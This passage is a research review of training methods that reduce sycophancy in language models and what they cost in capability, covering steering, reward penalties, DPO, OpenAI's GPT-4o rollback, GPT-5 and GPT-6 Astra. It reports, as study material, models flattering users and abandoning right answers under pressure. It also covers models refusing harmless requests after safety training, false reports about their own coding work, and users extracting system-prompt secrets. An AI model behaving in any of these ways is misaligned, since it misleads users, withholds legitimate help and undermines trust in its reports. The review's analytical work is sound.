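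predicted effect of removing weight w = −w × ∂(loss)/∂w

The loss here measures how improbable the sycophantic response is under the model, so a large positive estimate means that a weight supports sycophancy. The researchers made the same estimate for ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those prompts.

The altered models gave in less often, even on questions and under kinds of pressure that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. Their scores on reading comprehension, factual recall and programming stayed close to the originals. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt, so the change had not damaged their general ability to use context. However, they accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Ma and colleagues also found this kind of loss, which ordinary benchmarks miss.

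### Steering and reward penalties

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy while a model is answering, by subtracting a direction from its internal activity, a method called steering. This affects every prompt, including ones in which the user expresses no opinion, so strong steering can damage unrelated answers. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) considered only steering strengths that lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 5%, so the MMLU loss was bound to look small. Within this limit, steering reduced sycophancy in assistants, while steering with random features at the same strength did not.

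Steering during training is meant to avoid this problem. In the persona-vector method, which Runjin Chen and others proposed in 2025, researchers add a sycophantic direction to the model's activity while it trains. This is intended to reduce the need for training to build the same shift into the model's weights. They remove the direction after training, so it doesn't interfere with the finished model's answers. The method mainly aims to stop a model from becoming more sycophantic during training, whereas subtracting a direction later is an attempt to correct a model that is already sycophantic.

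Papadatos and Freedman instead changed the reward. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to give each response a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

A probe trained only on opinion questions penalised every kind of agreement, so the researchers added factual examples in which agreeing with a correct user did not count as sycophancy. To keep the penalty from dominating the original reward, they also set λ so that the penalty usually varied less than the reward.

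They tested the penalty by generating up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and keeping the comment with the highest reward for each poem. Choosing from more comments made the feedback more slanted towards the user's opinion of the poem under the original reward, but less slanted when the penalty was added. They did not train a language model on the new reward or run general benchmarks, and left the trade-off with performance to future work.

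### Mathematics and instruction following

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses a broader set of capability tests. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received the scores and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

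The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B and tested deference to a suggested answer, slanted feedback, and the Reddit disputes from ELEPHANT. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. The best of many attempts closed 26.4% of the gap overall. It closed 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on the disputes, which implies only about 8% on suggested answers, the form of sycophancy that most capability comparisons use.

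To check for side effects, the researchers gave each trained model 300 MMLU questions, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 instruction-following prompts from IFEval. They rejected a method only if the margin of error around one of its scores fell entirely below the margin around the original model's score. With so few questions, a score could drop by about 11 to 13 points and the method would still pass.

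Across the ten behaviours, the best methods left MMLU scores unchanged or higher in eight cases and GSM8K scores in seven, but IFEval scores fell in all ten. The largest IFEval drops, of 9.5 to 12 points, came with five behaviours other than sycophancy. Any one drop could be chance. If the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, but they aren't fully independent because several experiments started from the same model. Still, the pattern suggests that this kind of training tends to make small models slightly worse at following instructions, which MMLU scores alone would not have shown.

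Resisting users may not cause the drop, because the drop also appeared when the agents were reducing unrelated behaviours such as privacy violations. Short, intensive fine-tuning of a small model alone could explain it. The study has no control model trained for the same time on neutral material.

The researchers also restricted the agents' choices to find out which parts of a method mattered. With plain supervised fine-tuning, the best result closed only 4.5% of the gap when the agents could create their own data, and 6.0% when they had to use public datasets unchanged. Letting the agents keep the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of the original raised the figure to 18.7%. This technique is similar to BCT, and developers also use it to preserve a model's existing abilities. Protecting those abilities did not hinder the reduction of sycophancy here, although each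 figure comes from a single run.

Training that improves a model's behaviour can also make it refuse harmless requests. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT against jailbreaks, the share of successful attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. On another test, made up of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the share Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73%. They did not report refusals for the models they trained against sycophancy, but they warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant cues might learn to ignore too much, including details that the user cares about.

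### How researchers choose which results to report

Researchers usually train many versions of a model and report one. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the version with the best combined score on validation data:

combined score = 2 × avoidance × accuracy / (avoidance + accuracy)

Avoidance is the share of wrong suggestions that the model avoids, and accuracy is its ordinary MMLU score. A version that becomes less sycophantic but loses a lot of accuracy will rarely be selected, so the published results show how small the loss can be, and the typical loss may be larger. The results are still useful evidence because a developer can search for a good version in the same way, although the search limits losses only in the abilities included in the score.

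A higher combined score doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy, either. When the researchers applied ACT to only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, MMLU accuracy and avoidance were both 60.0%. Applying it to all the layers gave a higher combined score, with accuracy at 58.6% and avoidance at 64.0%. Someone who cared more about accuracy would have chosen the second-half version.

Choosing the best checkpoint from a single training run raises a similar problem. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B on 100 questions at ten points during training and kept the least sycophantic checkpoint. Sycophancy was lowest at an early checkpoint, at 23%, and later rose to 34%. One of the study's two accuracy scores peaked at the same checkpoint, at 73%, and later fell to 57%. With only 100 questions, each sycophancy rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so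 the best of ten checkpoints probably looks better than it is.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also describe the versions they rejected, which is rare and shows costs that reporting only the selected versions can hide. In two week-long searches, agents trained GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B to reduce ten harmful behaviours at once, one of which was sycophancy or encouraging delusions. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model.

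For GLM-4-32B, the best accepted version closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. The highest-scoring rejected version closed 64.5%, but its average rating for unnecessary refusals was 1.87 out of 10, compared with 1.01 for the original, on a scale that starts at 1. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. Of the 90 rejected versions of Qwen2.5-72B, 84 failed that check and 24 became significantly worse at school mathematics. The four with the highest safety scores failed the refusal check and also became significantly worse at mathematics.

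These models were trained to avoid ten behaviours at once, so the extra refusals may come mostly from training against the behaviours other than sycophancy, such as helping with harmful requests. The searches also stopped after a week, and a better method might reduce sycophancy as much without the extra refusals.

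## Whether less sycophantic models still accept good evidence

A model can learn to keep its right answers under pressure by refusing to change any answer. Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this because they present each question once and include no corrections. Ma and colleagues built a test that measures both resistance to pressure and acceptance of valid corrections. They found that training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. In many cases, this decline was much smaller when the training also included examples of good corrections.

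### Pressure after right answers, evidence after wrong ones

Ma and colleagues pressure the model only after a right answer and give it a reference note only after a wrong one, so they measure the rates of capitulation and evidence updating on different questions. The note is a Wikipedia extract for common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and obscure facts (PopQA), a written explanation for fact-checking (EX-FEVER), and a worked solution for mathematics (AQuA).

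In another version, the user presents the same note as an opinion, beginning with "I think". This wording lowered average updating by 7 to 15 percentage points in the four models, even before training.

The notes always support the right answer, and the pressure always favours a wrong one. A model could therefore get a perfect score by trusting anything labelled a reference note, so the test can't show whether it would reject a misleading one.

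### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues used DPO to train each model on preference pairs built from its own earlier behaviour. The anti-pressure pairs favoured keeping a right answer when the user pushed back, and the updating pairs favoured correcting a wrong answer when given evidence. A joint run used both kinds. The table shows, in percentage points, how anti-pressure training changed Llama-3.1-8B's results.

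| Question set | Capitulation | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the user's "I think" | Accuracy on the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |

Before training, Llama corrected about 80% of its wrong fact-checking answers when given a note. Training lowered that rate by 53.7 points, so the model left most of its wrong answers uncorrected even when given the evidence. On obscure facts, it improved on every measure.

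The form of the questions may explain part of this contrast, though Ma and colleagues don't test this. A fact-checking question has only two answers, true and false, so giving in to pressure and accepting a correction both mean switching to the other one, and a model can resist all pressure by never switching. A note about an obscure fact often contains the name that answers the question, which a model may adopt more easily.

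The next table counts the question sets, out of four per model, on which each kind of training worked and those on which it produced a trade-off. Anti-pressure training worked if capitulation fell, updating training worked if at least one updating rate rose, and joint training worked if both happened. A single-aim run produced a trade-off if the training worked but the other behaviour got worse. Joint training produced a trade-off if at least one of the three rates improved and at least one got worse.

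| Model | Anti-pressure: worked | Trade-off | Updating: worked | Trade-off | Joint: worked | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total of 16 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

In nine of the 12 successful anti-pressure results, updating declined. This count includes any decline, however small. The largest decline was 5.2 points or less in four of the nine and more than 10 points in the other five. Small changes are also hard to interpret because training alters which questions a model gets right at first, and therefore which questions are used to calculate each rate.

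Accuracy on plain questions did not reliably indicate these losses. Anti-pressure training raised accuracy in eight of the 16 cases and lowered it in the other eight, with changes ranging from −8.5 to +7.8 points. Llama-3.2-3B became slightly more accurate on all four question sets, yet its updating from reference notes fell by 18 to 19 points on both fact-checking and mathematics.

Joint training improved all three rates in nine of the 16 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking, it cut capitulation by 26.4 points, compared with 32.9 for anti-pressure training alone. Updating rose slightly, whereas it had fallen sharply with anti-pressure training alone. The model's plain accuracy didn't fall on any question set. For this model, much of the damage from anti-pressure training seems to have come from one-sided examples. Adding the updating examples didn't help Llama-3.2-3B on fact-checking,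 where updating from notes fell by 24.3 points, more than with anti-pressure training alone.

### The odd case of Qwen3-8B

Anti-pressure training made Qwen3-8B capitulate more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. On misconceptions, its capitulation rate and both of its updating rates rose by 11 to 13 points, so it may just have become more likely to change its answers in general.

Ma and colleagues point out that Qwen already gave in much less than the other models, which left little to improve. That explains a small improvement better than it explains an increase in capitulation. The choice of algorithm also seems to matter. When they fine-tuned Qwen on only the chosen responses, without the rejected ones, capitulation fell on three of the four sets, though by just 0.3 points on obscure facts. Irpan and colleagues had a similar result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least sycophantic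 model in their study. DPO made it more sycophantic, while fine-tuning on its own good answers did not. Two cases don't establish a rule, but DPO may be risky for a model that rarely gives in.

Imitation did not consistently remove the trade-off. Across the four models, anti-pressure training by imitation worked in 13 cases but reduced updating in nine of them. It also caused the largest accuracy loss in the study, 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking.

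### The proposed cause

Ma and colleagues suggest that the trade-off arises because models use much of the same machinery to give in to pressure and to accept evidence. To find that machinery, they scored each neuron and attention head by how much its response to the user's message changed the right answer's lead over the wrong one in log-probability:

score = average of (activity with the message − activity without it) × ∂(lead)/∂(activity)

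They then compared the components that scored highest for pressure with those that scored highest for evidence. On the misconception questions, the two groups shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Across all four question sets, the neuron overlap ranged from 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average shifts in activity caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84.

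Some of this similarity may be unrelated to changing an answer. Ma and colleagues compared each message with no message, so any general effect of receiving a follow-up would count towards both behaviours. A neutral follow-up would have been a better comparison. The cosine figures have another weakness, which Lee (2026) discovered in a related experiment in *Room to Reconsider*. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the measurement after shuffling the labels still gave 0.6 to 0.9.

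Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence that sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources depend on some of the same weights. They had made models less sycophantic by setting 1,000 weights to zero. When they repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinions, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with fresh examples of sycophancy reproduced 70–85% of the original weights. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some weights but not most of them, so it may be possible to change one without the other.

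Ma and colleagues tried to do that by steering. From the direction for pressure they subtracted the part that lay along the direction for evidence, and vice versa, so that pushing on one would disturb the other less:

new pressure direction = pressure direction − its projection onto the evidence direction

A setting counted as selective if both updating rates rose and capitulation didn't. The separation raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36. However, the test used only 120 misconception questions, so a single changed answer moved a rate by 1.2 to 2.6 points, and some settings qualified by a margin of one answer on each measure. The best result, a 10.3-point fall in Gemma's capitulation with gains of 6.2 and 9.9 points in its updating rates, came from steering without the separation.

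In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried the separated directions on five other models. They scored each model by how often it followed a supplied text minus how often it followed a user's wrong claim, so a higher score means better discrimination. Steering raised this score by 0 to 4.5 points. A plain instruction that explained the difference between evidence and unsupported claims raised it by 13 to 32 points.

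### Larger models and contrary ones

The same link appears in much larger models. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model adopted an answer proposed by the user, and how often it adopted one from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the model had been wrong and the proposed answer was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.

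Opus would score far better on a sycophancy test, but it also ignored most input from experts and textbooks. These averages include both wrong and right answers, so ignoring the input sometimes helped. Opus may also just be less likely to change its initial answers.

To rule out that explanation, Shapira and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the model the same. They told it to resist the user and mentioned no other source, yet it also followed trustworthy sources less. Across the four frontier models, the drop in following users and the drop in following sources had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 in two open-weight models, where the researchers also used steering.

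Overcorrection can also make a model move away from whatever the user says. *BeliefScope* (2026) reports a case in which an instruction to resist pressure reduced Gemma's net movement towards the user's claim but increased its total movement, because part of the movement had reversed. Suppose that a user's claim raises the probability of the suggested answer by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the rest. The average shift is zero, although the user has influenced every answer. A test that reports only the average can't distinguish this model from one that ignores pressure.

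### Rewarding resistance and evidence use separately

If one-sided training causes much of the loss, a developer could reward both behaviours from the start. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did this with a reward made of separate terms. They wrote 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion, each with one question and two opposing pieces of evidence. Within a group, the user always asserts the same opinion, whether as a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate, so the evidence contradicts the user in half the prompts.

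The reward compares each response, y, with b, the answer given to the same question and evidence without user pressure. A language-inference model estimates the probability that one text implies another ("entail") or contradicts it ("contra").

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − contra(b, y) | Keep the unpressured position |
| Context fidelity | entail(b, y) | Follow the evidence supplied |
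| Position consistency | entail(b, y) − contra(b, y), only when the evidence opposes the user | Take a clear position against the user |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | 1 if the response hedges, plus entail(user's opinion, y) | Discourage vagueness and flattery |
| Factual correctness | entail(b, y), only in mathematics and physics | Stay accurate |

Because b changes with the evidence, a model can't earn the full reward by repeating one position. But the "factual correctness" term has the same formula as context fidelity, so it adds weight to that signal and isn't an independent check of the answer.

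Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on unpressured answers, then trained them further with GRPO. To test each reward term, they trained Llama-3.1-8B without it. Removing the pressure term raised the shift between weak and strong pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, and removing the agreement penalty raised the agreement score from 0 to 0.29. Removing context fidelity halved the context score, and removing position consistency cut the measured difference between answers to opposing evidence from 0.42 to 0.24. Each term mostly affected its own measure, but the measures use the same language-inference model as the reward, so they partly test whether the models learned to increase that reward.

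SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark with different prompts, is a more independent test. On 200 questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The trained models still followed the wrong suggestion 53–64% of the time. Before training, the models gave in to "Are you sure?" at most 6% of the time, and training lowered that rate by 0 to 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was zero before training, which is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that the same model changed nearly all its least firm answers after a similar objection.

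It is less clear than the paper suggests that these models still used evidence well. Its main text treats a higher context score as better use of evidence, and Llama-3.1-8B's score on factual questions doubled from 0.09 to 0.18. But an appendix describes a higher score as a sign that the model pays less attention to the evidence. In that appendix, a simulated model that always agreed with the user scored 0.75, while a perfectly resistant one scored almost zero. The paper is also inconsistent about its measure of how far answers differ under opposing evidence. The main text defines this measure as an average probability, which cannot be negative, but reports a value of −0.78 after the first training stage.

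A simpler measure gives a more favorable result. When the evidence contradicted the user, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses that stayed consistent with the answer it gave without pressure rose from 95% to 97% on factual questions and from 90% to 96% on opinions. However, a vague response can also count as consistent, and the study includes no test in which a user corrects a wrong answer. It also reports no general benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether other abilities held up.

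The findings of Ma and colleagues therefore don't contradict those of Mohsin and colleagues. Mohsin's prompts give the model the evidence before it answers, and it has to stick with that evidence despite the user, whereas in Ma's the model has already given a wrong answer and has to abandon it. Mohsin's training is also closest to Ma's joint training, the version that most often improved both behaviours.

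### Giving the model room to reason

Rewarding good reasoning may preserve corrections better than rewarding resistance. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, had models explore several lines of reasoning, then rewarded each step by how much it reduced uncertainty about the correct answer, as well as rewarding a correct final answer:

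step reward = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

The test for overcorrection used 1,000 questions that each model had answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer but added, "I am not sure." The table shows how often models accepted the suggestion.

| Method | Llama-2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, told to think step by step | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
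| Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy examples | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| Step rewards | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

In the overcorrection test, models trained with step rewards accepted about as many right suggestions as untrained ones. They also resisted pressure far better. When a user objected to a right answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 59.6% after training. But the user in the overcorrection test offers a hesitant guess without evidence, so the test mainly shows whether a model can recognise a right answer when someone mentions it.

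Llama-2 and Qwen also scored modestly lower on ordinary benchmarks, losing between 0.6 and 2.9 points on each of programming, MMLU and school mathematics. Without a control model, it isn't clear how much of that drop comes from resisting users.

Lee's experiments suggest that short replies can make the trade-off look worse than it is. After each answer, a user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) to reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points after the objection. Whether an objection helps depends on a simple balance. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned:

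change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The change is positive when the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). With long replies, Qwen3-4B had an initial accuracy of 66%, below its threshold of about 76%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so the same values of c and k could reduce its accuracy.

Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, which suggests a general tendency to change answers. It didn't help with long replies. Steering Qwen3-4B without letting it reason cut capitulation from 6.1% to zero, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Ma and colleagues' steering test also excluded reasoning, because it scored ready-made answers. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the user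 never supplied evidence, so the results don't show that reasoning would have prevented the losses in Ma's trained models.

### Separating a claim from the evidence beside it

Real messages often mix opinion with evidence. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested 19 models. Evidence in the prompt often improved their answers to neutral questions, but many models still moved towards a user's claim when it contradicted the evidence.

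He and colleagues built a training-free method for such cases. The model first quotes the parts of the prompt that express user pressure and the parts that supply relevant information. It then answers the original prompt with less attention on the pressure and more on the information. In Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the rate of following wrong claims from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised the rate of following the supplied text from 50.5% to 60.2%. Rewriting the prompt to remove the user's opinion cut the rate of following wrong claims to 9.3% but also lowered the rate of following the supplied text to 31.3%.

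The supplied texts in this test are deliberately false, and the model earns points for following them, so "updating" here means relying on a document, not judging its quality. The method also works best when it blocks attention to the user's claims only partially. When He and colleagues blocked it completely, Qwen followed only 1.9% of the wrong claims, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%.

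## What AI developers changed and reported

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing in a fairly small model. AI developers work with much larger models and change many things in each release. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. A few months later, the company trained its next model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. GPT-5 was also more accurate, so accuracy can improve while sycophancy falls. But GPT-5 differs from earlier models in too many ways for OpenAI's results to show whether the sycophancy training made it less capable than it would otherwise have been.

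### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

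OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

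The analysis by Shapira and colleagues helps explain how such changes can add up. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the primary reward gives agreeing responses 0.5 less than correcting ones. With β = 1 and no other differences in reward, training lowers agreement to about 29%. Now suppose a developer makes three changes, each of which raises the reward for agreement by 0.2. Any one alone would leave agreement at 33%, still below the original 40%, and the developer might not notice the difference. All three together would raise agreement to 42%.

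Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

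None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI gave no sycophancy or capability scores for the update, so it is unclear whether the extra sycophancy came with any gain in ability. The episode does show that a model can do well on ordinary capability tests while becoming much more sycophantic, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with MMLU. It also supports the view that a developer's choice of rewards strongly affects sycophancy, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for versions trained with and without the user ratings.

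Restoring the old version removed the other April changes along with the sycophancy, so if users lost any benefits as a result, making the model less sycophantic was not necessarily the cause.

OpenAI promised in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.

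### Sycophancy training in GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's safety report on the models, describes how it collected responses to conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) adds that the training included examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much.

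OpenAI removed a reward that had favoured agreement and trained directly against sycophancy, as Papadatos and Freedman had proposed doing with a penalty. It had also used a system prompt to restrain GPT-4o, but it notes that prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

The table shows the sycophancy scores next to results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access.

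| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in offline test (%) | 14.5 | 5.2 | – | 4.0 |
| SimpleQA, correct (%) | 44 | 46 | 54 | 55 |
| SimpleQA, wrong (%) | 52 | 47 | 46 | 40 |

The sycophancy score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. On a test of factual accuracy, correct answers rose by two points and wrong answers fell by five, so the new model seems to have answered fewer questions. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web browsing available, gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses containing a major factual error.

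The baseline is the most recent GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement is more than a recovery from the April mistake.

OpenAI wrote the offline prompts to provoke sycophancy, so the 14.5% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4o was sycophantic in everyday use. The company also measured real conversations in early A/B tests. Sycophantic responses were less common from gpt-5-main than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these relative changes, and a 70% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

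GPT-5's best-known capability scores are harder to pair with a change in sycophancy. They include 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. OpenAI ran these tests at a high reasoning setting, whereas the A/B results are for the fast model. The reasoning model has a low sycophancy score, but the comparison includes no score for o3, the model it replaced, so it is unclear how much less sycophantic OpenAI's reasoning models became.

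### Where GPT-5 got worse or remained uncertain

The fast model, gpt-5-main, did worse than GPT-4o on tests of what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, under which system prompt instructions take priority over a user's. In one test, a user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt. In another, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system prompt forbids it. Although gpt-5-main was less likely to flatter users, it was more likely to let them override its instructions. OpenAI does not link this to the sycophancy training, and many other changes could have caused it.

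OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was significantly better at following instructions, including users' custom instructions. This is some evidence against the worry that a model trained to resist users will also resist their ordinary requests. But the result reflects the whole release, so it can't rule out a small loss in instruction following from the training against sycophancy.

The sycophancy scores may also be unreliable. OpenAI used one set of scores to train the models and another to test them, without saying whether the same grader produced both. If it did, the models may partly have learned to produce answers that grader scores well. The company checked its factuality grader against people and found 75% agreement, but its section on sycophancy gives no equivalent figure. The A/B tests make it less likely that the improvement is limited to artificial prompts, but they don't show whether people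 would agree with the grader.

Outside tests support only part of the reported improvement. When Cheng and colleagues ran ELEPHANT, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on disputes but worst of all the models on unsupported assumptions. OpenAI's API provided the reasoning model, so they probably didn't test the fast model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Even so, their results suggest that training against one measure of sycophancy may not reduce other forms.

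### Tone and user satisfaction

OpenAI also made GPT-5 less effusive and reduced its use of emojis. It introduced four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), which ranged from concise and professional to thoughtful and supportive. OpenAI reports that all four met or exceeded its internal standard on sycophancy. This fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that a model can separate praise from agreement. But OpenAI doesn't give the standard or the scores, so the supportive personality could still be more sycophantic than the others.

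OpenAI acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. It argues that GPT-5 avoided this by improving in other ways, but gives no satisfaction scores. Later that August, OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal, according to Tangermann, in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. The headline describes the change as an increase in sycophancy, but OpenAI's quoted words are about warmth. The scores published at launch may not apply to the model after this change.

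### What a better release can prove

GPT-5 shows that a developer can release a model that is both less sycophantic and more accurate than its predecessor. But reducing sycophancy could still have made the model less accurate than it would otherwise have been. If better data and training methods had raised SimpleQA accuracy by four points and the reward used to reduce sycophancy had lowered it by two, OpenAI would have reported the same two-point gain.

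To measure the effect on capability, OpenAI would need to train a second GPT-5 the same way but without the sycophancy reward. Doing this for a whole model would be expensive, but smaller comparisons of this kind are part of normal development. OpenAI describes testing many training adjustments independently before combining them into an update. Developers may therefore already have much better evidence on this question than they publish. But the April update shows that testing changes separately can miss their combined effects.

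Researchers have rerun stages of OLMo 3's and Tülu-3's training, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-5 because its training data and parameters are private. Irpan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reducing sycophancy on a closed model's capabilities when they applied consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

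In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment include no separate sycophancy score. The closest results concern honesty and how the model treats vulnerable users:

| Test | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| False or misleading reports about its own coding work | About a quarter as common |
| Failing to admit that a search tool was unavailable | About a tenth as common |
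| Long simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | More responses within OpenAI's safety policies |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Fewer refusals and fewer excessive caveats |
| HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical uses | 64.7, up from 60.5 |

The two honesty results are for the highest reasoning setting. The behavior they measure overlaps with sycophancy, since a model that falsely claims to have finished a task is telling the user what they want to hear. But a model can report its own work honestly and still praise a bad business plan or accept a false claim. The evaluation of conversations about emotional reliance is closer to social sycophancy, although it measures whether responses follow OpenAI's policies, not whether the model sides with the user too readily.

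Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that training against several bad behaviours at once often made models refuse too much. OpenAI, however, reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. A developer can evidently avoid excessive refusals in a large model, at least when it can also improve the rest of the training.

OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the way it grades responses in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. With so many changes, it is even harder to isolate the effect of any one of them by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol than by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.

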